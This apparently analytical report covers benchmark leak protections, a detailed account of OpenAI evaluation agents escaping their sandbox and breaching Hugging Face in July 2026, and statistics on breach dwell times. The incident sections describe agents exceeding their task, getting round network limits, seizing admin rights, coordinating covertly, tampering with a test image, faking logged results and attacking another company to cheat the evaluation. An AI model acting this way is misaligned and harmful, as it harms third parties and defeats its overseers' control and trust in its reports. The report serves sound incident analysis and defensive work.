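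Holding back the answer key protects ARC-AGI much less than it protects FrontierMath. ARC-AGI's puzzles are, by design, ones that ordinary people can solve, so anyone with the questions can produce the answers with little effort. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A company could still pay mathematicians to solve the 53 problems whose statements it has, but such a deliberate effort would be harder to explain as an accident.

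### What the protections can do

A canary string is a long random code included in every file of a benchmark. Ordinary text doesn't contain it, so developers can filter out any document that does. The code can also reveal a leak afterwards, because a model that can complete it from the first half was probably trained on a document that contained it. The method fails if someone copies the questions to a forum without the code, or translates them. It also depends on developers running the filter, and OpenAI calls for "strict adherence".

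OpenAI also recommends password protection for published datasets. Encrypting the answers keeps them from programs that collect web pages for training, which don't usually open locked files. It doesn't stop someone from unlocking the file and posting the contents.

Scoring on a separate server keeps the answers out of the development environment. The developer submits its model's replies and receives a total score. Each score reveals a little about the answers, so the operator has to limit the number of attempts. The model must also have no access to the server, since an AI agent may target the answers or the scoring system, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face breach.

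Writing new questions is the most direct remedy for a leak, but it is expensive and makes old and new scores hard to compare. A commenter on the LessWrong post about OpenAI's funding estimated from job advertisements that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Part of the answer to a new problem may also already be published. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. Epoch allows such searches, so this wasn't cheating, but the problem turned out to be easier than intended.

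One FrontierMath contributor asked how anyone could check a promise not to train on the problems. Access logs kept by people outside the research team would partly solve this, because they could show whether a training job had opened the solutions. They wouldn't show what a researcher remembered after reading a solution, or what happened to a copy stored elsewhere.

Of these measures, a held-out set gives the best estimate of how much a leak has raised the score, but it has to be large. The formula for detecting a sabotaged training run applies here, with a standard deviation of 50 points for a single question that half of models would get right. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point gap, a tester needs about 390 questions whose answers the developer has and another 390 whose answers it doesn't. The total is more than twice the 338 problems in FrontierMath.

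### Wrong scores without a leak

A benchmark can keep every answer secret and still give wrong scores if the answers or the scoring code contain mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. By 12 June, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42 percent of the total. Some of the faulty problems had been in use since the benchmark's launch 19 months earlier.

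Secrecy probably made these errors last longer, because few people could check the answers. But errors can also last in public benchmarks. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified were public for 18 months before OpenAI's audit. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, partly because it found fewer and milder leaks there. Its *Separating signal from noise* has since estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

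Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) gives that figure for a set-up with memory-management features designed by OpenAI, and 62.7 percent for the foundation's own standard set-up on the same day. Neither number is an error, but a reader who sees only one could badly misjudge the model.

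All of these differences came from honest mistakes or open choices. Someone with write access to the scoring code could produce similar ones on purpose, and a small change might be enough. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems, each worth about two percentage points, and had to correct the scores of five model versions.

To guard against this, a tester can publish a hash of the questions, answers and scoring code with each result. The hash doesn't reveal their contents, but if it differs between two models' results, the scores may not be comparable. The tester should also save each model's original replies. If someone later finds a mistake in the answer key, the tester can re-mark those replies instead of running the model again, which may be impossible if the company has withdrawn it.

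## OpenAI's evaluation environment and the Hugging Face breach

Keeping benchmark answers secret is harder when the model being tested can search for them. In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI escaped the company's research environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Nobody at OpenAI had asked these agents to attack another company, but some staff had known since late May that agents were misusing the research environment, and the work continued.

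### What the environment was supposed to allow and block

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran every attempt in a sandbox, a virtual computer where an agent can write and run code without affecting anything outside it. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

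The rules for network access varied by task. OpenAI intended some sandboxes to have no internet access and gave others limited browsing through a controlled cache. Agents often need to install software packages, so sandboxes could also contact Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on. This kept the sandboxes from connecting to public sites such as PyPI, but it also meant that agents with no internet access could reach a program that had it.

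Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for this package service. An agent could therefore leave a file there for agents in other sandboxes to read, and the service would presumably have recorded the same account for all of them. Separate credentials would have made this activity easier to trace but might not have prevented it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by an AI evaluation non-profit with a researcher from Redwood Research, points out that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

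The agents ran without several of OpenAI's production safeguards. The company had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, because it couldn't measure how well a model attacks software if the model refused to try. The agents also lacked the instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its commercial products, and the second model that reviews risky actions.

OpenAI also didn't run monitors on the models' reasoning during these evaluations, which is harder to justify. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and that they covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. A monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning doesn't change what the agent can do, so it wouldn't have spoiled the measurement.

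### The warnings and the partial repair

In the earliest case OpenAI has found, on 20 April, an agent wrote a file unrelated to installing software to the package service. On 12 May, during a training run, another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

By 26 May, agents had found a way to make the package service fetch pages from the internet for them. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't describe any action that followed.

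Agents gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents then sent the service so many requests that it crashed late on 4 July. This time the responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the route by which agents had become administrators. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. The leaders handling the incident didn't know how important the board was.

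Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The rebuilt service still accepted some requests without a login, and agents could still make it contact the internet. The agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service started, and had a new message board by that evening.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July, agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

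On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected to the package service. While investigating on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already revoked credentials on OpenAI's list while dealing with its own intruder, which is Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

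| Counting from | Until | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First unexpected file, 20 April | Alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, 19 July | 90 days |
| Internal team sees unauthorised internet access, about 26 May | The same alert | About 54 days |
| Network-scanning alert, 27 June | The same alert | 22 days |
| Evaluations resume, 7 July | First secrets taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | 4 days |
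| First secrets taken, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents, 13 July | About two and a half days |
| First secrets taken, 11 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, 20 July | 4 days |

Dwell time is a poor measure of what went wrong at OpenAI, because the delay came after detection. If the compromise began on 26 May, when agents got round the network restrictions, somebody noticed it almost at once and the dwell time was close to zero. By early July, people at OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet, were leaving one another messages and had taken over the package service, but nobody with the authority to stop the work seems to have known all of this. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

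### What the agents wanted

In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for solutions to ExploitGym and had inferred that Hugging Face might store them. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, similarly describes the entire intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

METR agrees that the agents were trying to cheat but thinks they were mainly looking for a way to fool the scoring program. Within hours of setting up the new message board, they had worked out from public information how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag and reject any that came from a shortcut. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face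 would show how the program worked.

OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for agents that already had a correct flag but kept attacking for days. OpenAI's August summary also describes this behaviour, although the technical report published the same day mostly describes a search for solutions. The difference matters to anyone who runs a benchmark because, on METR's explanation, the scoring code is as much a target as the answers.

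Broken tasks made cheating more attractive. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent are impossible to solve in the intended way. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. The longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely the agent was to use the board.

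METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway, while a few refused.

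### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one machine. They gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster. They also copied credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's private network and its messaging system, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

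The most worrying possibility was that the agents had tampered with models or datasets on Hugging Face, because other developers download these and a doctored file could have spread the attack to many more development environments. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that it checked its own published software and found it clean. Agents altered one private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never reached a release.

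When Hugging Face published that statement, it was still working out whether the breach had affected customers' data. OpenAI's later account shows that it had. One agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, and another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. The downloaded file belonged to CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, so the attack also compromised the secrecy of an evaluation set.

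Agents had entered other people's systems along the way. They based the attack in an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login. OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. As with the open Ray clusters, some of these systems were already exposed before the attack.

### What they reached at OpenAI

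The worst damage inside OpenAI came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Agents gained administrator control of a cluster that supported the research sandboxes and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that was supposed to detect intruders. They also set up connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal research systems to the internet.

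Most of this happened after the alert, which came at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products. It does not report any access to model weights or training data.

The agents also altered a benchmark. A container image is a packaged copy of a program and its settings, from which a computer can start identical copies. From 9 July, an agent worked on getting an altered image into the package service under the name of a trusted CyberGym image, so that its own test would start from the altered one. This would have let the agent take control of the program it was supposed to attack and pass the task.

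OpenAI confirmed that the swap succeeded inside the package service's store but found no evidence that any workload later downloaded or ran the altered image. METR reached a similar result for the period up to 13 July. Agents had built easier versions of many test programs and seem to have got them into the store, but METR never saw one replace a real test.

A sandbox that fetched the trusted image by name could not detect the change. If it had specified the image's hash, the altered copy would have failed the check. Without that check, the swap could also have affected other evaluations, and a model might have passed a test that somebody had made easier.

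### How each company noticed

Hugging Face discovered the breach with a system that uses a language model to sort through security records. The system connected several signals and flagged them together, since no single event revealed the agents. Hugging Face says the intruder was inside its systems for about two and a half days, so detection took at most about that long, according to a passage skybrian quotes in the forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

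The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours instead of days. Commercial models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator studying attack commands from someone planning to use them, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about 7,700 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions took place on Saturday 11 July.

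OpenAI's alarms responded to side effects of the agents' activity: the network scan in June, the crash in July and the unusual use of accounts on 19 July. Its monitoring raised an alert within about a day of the agents becoming administrators, but OpenAI misjudged what the alert meant.

OpenAI's responders had a harder judgement to make than Hugging Face's, who had no reason to expect an attack from inside their dataset servers. ExploitGym exists to make agents attack software, so some suspicious activity on the research network was normal, and an experienced engineer could easily have taken the scan for part of the test. This may explain the advice on 27 June. It is a weaker excuse for the restart on 7 July, when responders had just found that somebody had taken over a shared service.

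Hugging Face's response may be only part of the reason the attack ended. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all 11 main coordinators it identified, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. An outside process probably shut them down, but METR could not identify it. Activity on the message board had already fallen substantially when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

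### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training, where the research model had learned to look for shortcuts because they were rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the model.

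The company also blames the agents' persistence at impossible tasks, their unauthorised communication, and their willingness to take on one another's goals. In one case, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

The other causes are ordinary security failures. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service. Willison (2026) writes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes for the repaired version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. OpenAI had not extended its production safeguards to the evaluations, and it admits weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings.

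Commentators disagree about how new the incident is. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that exposed service credentials enabled most of what the agents did once they were running code at Hugging Face, and that the remedy is still least privilege and short-lived credentials. OpenAI considers the incident a critical shift because hundreds of agents shared discoveries and combined small weaknesses faster than people could.

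SANS is right about the remedy, because each stage of the attack depended on a credential that gave more access than it should have or a service that didn't require one. OpenAI is also right that a small weakness is now more dangerous, because several hundred agents searched for days and found a combination that a human attacker might never have found.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, responders blocked ExploitGym from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They later removed the package service from the sandbox environment. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model and related models, and had locked away their weights. Six days later, it found another checkpoint from the same family still in use. That finding supports keeping a complete inventory of checkpoints.

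In its longer-term changes to isolation, OpenAI assumes that agents will break through at least one barrier. High-risk code must now run in a stronger type of sandbox with two independent layers of network restrictions, so that a flaw in one layer isn't enough to let an agent escape. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can reach. It also prohibits high-risk workloads from getting internet access indirectly through another system, which is how the agents got out.

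OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and evaluations where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also adding sensors to individual machines and decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. Some of this work is unfinished, including a tool for halting a particular evaluation across the whole company.

The change most relevant to what went wrong concerns the authority to stop a run. OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts from the reasoning monitors, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation on 27 June, whereas the new rule would make pausing the default after such an alert.

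A 30-minute limit would also have made a large difference on 19 July, when the agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. However, that alert came from a general security tool, and the published rule covers only the reasoning monitors. Researchers will also lose research time to each false alarm under the rule, and if false alarms are frequent, people may be tempted to dismiss alarms quickly.

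### How far anyone has checked OpenAI's account

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has confirmed this estimate, and it may be too favourable because OpenAI used lessons from this incident to improve its monitors' detection of the same behaviour. Even if the estimate is correct, an extra day's warning is a modest gain, and it helps only if someone acts on it. People at OpenAI had already seen unauthorised internet access about 46 days before the breach and received an alert 14 days before it.

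OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The result supports using those safeguards in more evaluations, but it needs similar caution because it comes from the company's own tests.

METR provides the best independent evidence, which is strongest on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied the message board and the records of about 1,300 agents. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the records covered well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

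OpenAI set the scope of METR's review. METR did not assess the safeguards, the full extent of the compromise, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. It also did not cover the warnings in May or the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. The account of who knew what inside OpenAI and why the evaluations continued is therefore based on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, but METR states that the report discloses any other removals important to its conclusions.

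The investigators couldn't read all the records themselves, so they gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They acknowledge that these copies made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying and could in principle have lied.

Some of the records were also unreliable, because in at least 96 of them, about 7 percent, an agent had faked the recorded result of one of its own commands. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the records METR received, which METR believed were the real ones.

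METR cites an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that agents from other developers have also set up improvised message boards. OpenAI's review found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter a few more accounts during other evaluations, though none of these incidents was as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

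## How long compromises last before discovery

At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the first sighting of agents with unauthorised internet access and the alert that led the company to stop the evaluation. For comparison, the table lists the cases by how long each compromise lasted, from longest to shortest. It also includes SolarWinds, an American software company, because intruders spent more than a year in the systems it used to build its products.

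| Case | Start | Discovery | Duration | What was at stake | Who found it | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's download link | 20 July 2020 | 22 June 2023 | 1,069 days, until Microsoft disabled it | Private files and keys, public models | Wiz | Exposure |
| Ding at Google | 21 May 2022 | About 29 December 2023 | 587 days | Designs for AI supercomputers | Google | Compromise |
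| SolarWinds | 4 September 2019 | 12 December 2020 | 465 days | Build system and customers' networks | FireEye, a customer | Compromise |
| One Ray cluster | 5 September 2023 | By late March 2024 | Almost 7 months | Computing power, and whatever the cluster could open | Oligo | Compromise |
| Intern at ByteDance | June 2024 | By August 2024 | At most 3 months | Training jobs | ByteDance | Alleged compromise |
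| OpenAI's research environment | About 26 May 2026 | Noticed at once, stopped after an alert on 19 July | About 54 days | Package service, later stored secrets | OpenAI | Compromise, mostly after detection |
| Microsoft's test account | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 6 to 7 weeks | Company email, later source code | Microsoft | Compromise |
| Mercor | 24 March 2026 | By 30 March 2026 | At most 6 days | Specialists' records, some customer data | Mercor | Compromise |
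| PyTorch's nightly build | 25 December 2022 | 30 December 2022 | 5 days | Keys and files on users' machines | Not disclosed | Exposure |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July 2026 | At most about 2.5 days | Credentials, private code and data | Hugging Face | Compromise |
| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | The same day | 79 minutes to the first report, 152 to quarantine | Secrets on users' machines | FutureSearch | Exposure |

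The longest case in the table lasted about ten thousand times as long as the shortest, but the durations don't all measure the same thing. Microsoft's link is the longest case, although nobody has proved that anyone misused it. The two package figures measure how long people could download malicious code, not how long the attackers then kept access to the machines that ran it.

The measured length of even a proven compromise depends on which events mark its start and end. Ding's would be less than half as long if counted from May 2023, when his main series of uploads ended, and OpenAI's would be close to zero if counted only to the first sighting.

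### SolarWinds

SolarWinds made Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. According to the timeline it published in January 2021, intruders had entered its systems by 4 September 2019. That autumn they practised by inserting harmless code into Orion. On 20 February 2020 they began using a tool that added malicious code to Orion as the build system assembled it. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, and as many as 18,000 customers received it.

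The intruders removed their tool from the build machines on 4 June. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the malicious code in December while investigating a theft from its own network. By then the tool had been gone for 191 days, so an inspection of the build machines that autumn might have found nothing wrong. Checking the software's signature would not have revealed the change either, because the signature was valid, but comparing the software with a copy built independently from the same source code could have.

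The estimated duration also grew after the first investigation. In May 2021 the company's chief executive said the intruders might have been present since January 2019, which would make the dwell time about 23 months instead of 15. The American and British governments attribute the attack to the SVR, the Russian intelligence service that later entered Microsoft's test account.

This compromise of a development environment shows that an intruder can stay for more than a year in the systems that produce a widely used product, even when the product's customers include security companies. It happened in the ordinary software industry and didn't involve training data or model weights.

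### Mandiant's figures

The best-known general figure comes from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches for the affected organisations. In its 2025 investigations, the median dwell time (the time from intrusion to discovery) was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

The median time to discovery was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs under false identities. This figure is a better comparison for a developer with valuable weights than the overall median, because spies and false employees benefit from staying hidden.

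SecurityWeek reports that the median time before discovery fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023. Better detection probably explains some of the drop, but the mix of attackers matters too. Ransomware gangs have to contact their victims to demand money, and in 44 percent of the ransomware cases in 2025 the victim first heard of the breach from the attacker. When gangs make contact after a few days, the median falls even if victims' security hasn't improved. The median rose in 2025, possibly because Mandiant handled many espionage and North Korean cases that year.

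Across all its investigations, Mandiant found that 52 percent of organisations first detected the compromise themselves, up from 43 percent in 2024. Third parties told another 34 percent, and the attackers told the remaining 14 percent. In the table of cases, the affected company made the discovery in six of eleven, a similar share. However, these cases are too few to confirm Mandiant's figure, and they were chosen because they became public.

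Investigators can also underestimate dwell time when the evidence of the first entry has disappeared. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the example of BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that intruders install on network equipment. It went undetected for almost 400 days on average, while many organisations keep logs for only 90. An investigator with only those logs may know that the intruder was already there when the logs begin, but not for how long.

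### IBM's figures

IBM's annual study reports much longer times. IBM sponsors the study, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data (IBM, 2026). The latest edition covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the mean time to identify and contain a breach as 247 days, of which identification took 183. Only the identification time is comparable to dwell time. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that the 247-day total was a 2.5 percent increase, after several years of decline.

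IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) counts a breach if it "potentially put at risk" personal, financial or other confidential records, so the study includes exposures that may never have been used. Malicious attacks caused 51 percent of the breaches, human error 26 percent and IT failures 23 percent.

The researchers interviewed executives and technical staff instead of examining the machines. They also excluded very small and very large breaches, and those in the sample ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records. Counting records works for a stolen customer database, but it's hard to say how many records a model checkpoint contains. The study might therefore not cover the theft of a checkpoint, the most valuable file at an AI company.

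In the 2025 edition, organisations took an average of 196 days to identify a breach that came through a supplier, 194 for one by a malicious insider and 162 for one caused by an employee's mistake. The order is plausible, since insiders and suppliers already have the victim's trust. But IBM warns that the sample isn't random and doesn't support margins of error, so a difference of a few days means little, including the rise from 241 to 247 days.

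Mandiant's 14 days is a median and IBM's 183 is a mean, so the two figures don't necessarily contradict each other. A few very long breaches can raise the mean far above the median. For example, five breaches that last 2, 5, 14, 60 and 834 days have a median of 14 days and a mean of 183. The two studies also cover different breaches, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from comparing a median with a mean.

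### Malicious packages

The start of a compromise is easier to date in public package registries, because they record when each package was uploaded. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that known malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days before they were publicly reported, with a median of 67. One lasted 1,216 days after someone took over an abandoned project. PyPI had the longest average of the three registries studied.

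Those figures describe the years before 2020, and package registries now respond faster. PyPI (2025) handled more than 2,000 malware reports that year, 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within a day. However, these times start when a report arrives, so they would leave out the 79 minutes before the first of 13 users reported the LiteLLM compromise.

Less popular malicious packages can go unreported for far longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole AWS credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Even if PyPI had removed it within an hour of the first report, it would have been available for more than three and a half years.

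Discovery doesn't always end the exposure either. In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), 72 percent of the malicious packages remained available for a long time after discovery. Some organisations install packages from a mirror, a copy of PyPI on another server, and some mirrors don't delete a package when PyPI does. A research cluster that uses such a mirror could install a malicious package after PyPI has removed it.

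### Leaked credentials

Passwords and keys can stay usable even longer. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, retested those it had confirmed as valid in 2022. According to its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025, and 64 percent still worked a year later.

At that rate, owners disable about one in twelve of the remaining credentials each year, and half would stop working after roughly eight more years. Newer leaks are similar, with 77 percent of the valid credentials that GitGuardian found in 2025 still working when it retested them. The company suggests that owners avoid replacing keys because they fear breaking the systems that depend on them.

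These figures measure exposure and don't show whether thieves used the keys. They also come from a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, and they cover leaked credentials in general, not specifically those for AI systems. They still support the concern about LiteLLM's users, because they suggest that many owners don't replace a key even when it is publicly visible. Owners have even less reason to replace a key that a thief has copied in secret.

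### Why the figures can't be merged

| Source | What it counts | When the clock starts | When it stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Intrusions it investigated in 2025 | The attacker enters | The victim detects the attacker or is told | Median 14 days |
| IBM | Breaches of records, including accidents | The breach begins | The organisation identifies it | Mean 183 days |
| *Backstabber's Knife Collection* | Known malicious packages | Upload | Public report | Mean 209 days, median 67 |
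| PyPI | Malware reports in 2025 | A report arrives | PyPI handles it | 92% within a day |
| GitGuardian | Leaked credentials confirmed as valid in 2022 | The leak is confirmed | The owner disables the credential | 64% still valid in January 2026 |

One attack could appear in every row with a different duration. PyPI would count the LiteLLM attack as a report it handled in 72 minutes, while a study of packages would count 79 minutes from upload to report. If Mandiant or IBM included the breach at Mercor, they would record up to six days. A stolen key that later appeared in a public leak could stay in GitGuardian's data for years. An average of these numbers would count the same attack several times and would not measure any particular interval.

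### Development compared with production

None of these datasets separates development environments from production. Mandiant sorts its cases by industry, type of attacker and method of entry. IBM sorts breaches by industry, cause and where the organisation stored the data. IBM's "research" category, which includes think tanks and market research firms, made up 2 percent of the 2025 sample, or about 12 organisations.

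More than 20 percent of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study reported a breach aimed at an AI model or application. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92 percent of those organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. However, this category includes customer-service chatbots as well as models on training clusters. The only AI-related duration in the 2025 edition is for breaches involving AI tools that employees used without permission. These took 247 days to identify and contain, compared with 241 for all breaches, but that figure doesn't show how long breaches of training clusters last.

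The claim that compromises last longer in development than in production therefore rests on individual cases. Several of these compromises lasted a long time, but showing a difference would require similar cases from production at the same companies.

The attack on Hugging Face provides the closest available comparison. Hugging Face detected the agents in its production systems within about two and a half days, while OpenAI took 54 days to stop the activity that began in its research environment. However, the agents behaved more aggressively at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's delay came mostly after detection, so the difference is weak evidence of how visible the agents were in each environment.

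The breach of Microsoft's test account also suggests that intruders can go unnoticed in a test environment, because the company found them only after they had reached corporate email. But they may have left the test environment quickly, so the case doesn't show that they could have stayed there unnoticed for longer.

A proper comparison would require data on the environment where each compromise began and the dates it started and ended. Firms that investigate breaches probably have this information for many of their cases. If they published it, even without naming the victims, researchers could test the claim.

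### The compromises nobody has found

A study of dwell time can include only compromises that somebody has discovered. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), for example, reconstructs 12 hijackings of software packages and sensibly includes an incident only if a public advisory or later analysis names the malicious versions.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. It assumes that compromises begin at a steady rate over a 24-month period and take an average of 24 months to discover. Delays follow an exponential distribution, so an undiscovered compromise has the same chance of being found each month, however old it is. A count at the end of the period includes only the cases discovered by then.

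A compromise that began t months before the count has a chance of 1 − e^(−t/24) of being known. That is 63 percent for one that began on the first day, but only 4 percent for one that began a month ago. The average over all starting dates is

share known = 1 − (m ÷ T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

where T is the length of the period and m is the true average delay. With both at 24 months, the answer is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. Of 100 compromises, 63 are still secret.

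The 37 known cases also tend to be the ones discovered quickly. A compromise that takes d months to discover is known only if it began at least d months before the end of the period, so the number of known cases with that delay is proportional to (24 − d) × e^(−d/24). Their average delay is 24 × (3 − e), or about 6.8 months. Someone who looked only at these cases would conclude that discovery takes less than a third as long as it actually does.

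The same calculation with other true averages shows how little the known cases reveal about slow discovery:

| True average delay | Share known after 24 months | Average delay among known cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% | 2.6 months |
| 24 months | 37% | 6.8 months |
| 120 months | 9% | 7.7 months |

In this model, the average time to discovery among known cases can never exceed eight months, however long discovery typically takes. Known cases understate the true average only slightly when discovery is fast, but an observed average of about seven months is also consistent with a true average of two years or ten years.

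If no new compromises begin and the same person counts again 24 months later, 77 percent of the cases will be known, with an average delay before discovery of 13.7 months. Because later counts include more cases, the record for a given year tends to look worse as time passes.

The model doesn't apply directly to Mandiant's median, because Mandiant selects cases by the year of the investigation, regardless of when the intrusion began. If compromises had started at a steady rate for decades, the old ones discovered each year would make up for the recent ones still hidden. But attacks may be increasing, in which case recent compromises, which can only have been found after short delays, are overrepresented. If the true average delay were 24 months and the number of new compromises doubled every year, the cases found in a given year would have an average delay of about 10 months. In either case,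 the data omit compromises that nobody ever finds.

The model fits AI development environments better, because most of what they hold is new. A theft of weights from a model that finished training a year ago can't yet have a dwell time of two years. Dwell times in the public cases may therefore be short partly because longer compromises have had little time to surface.

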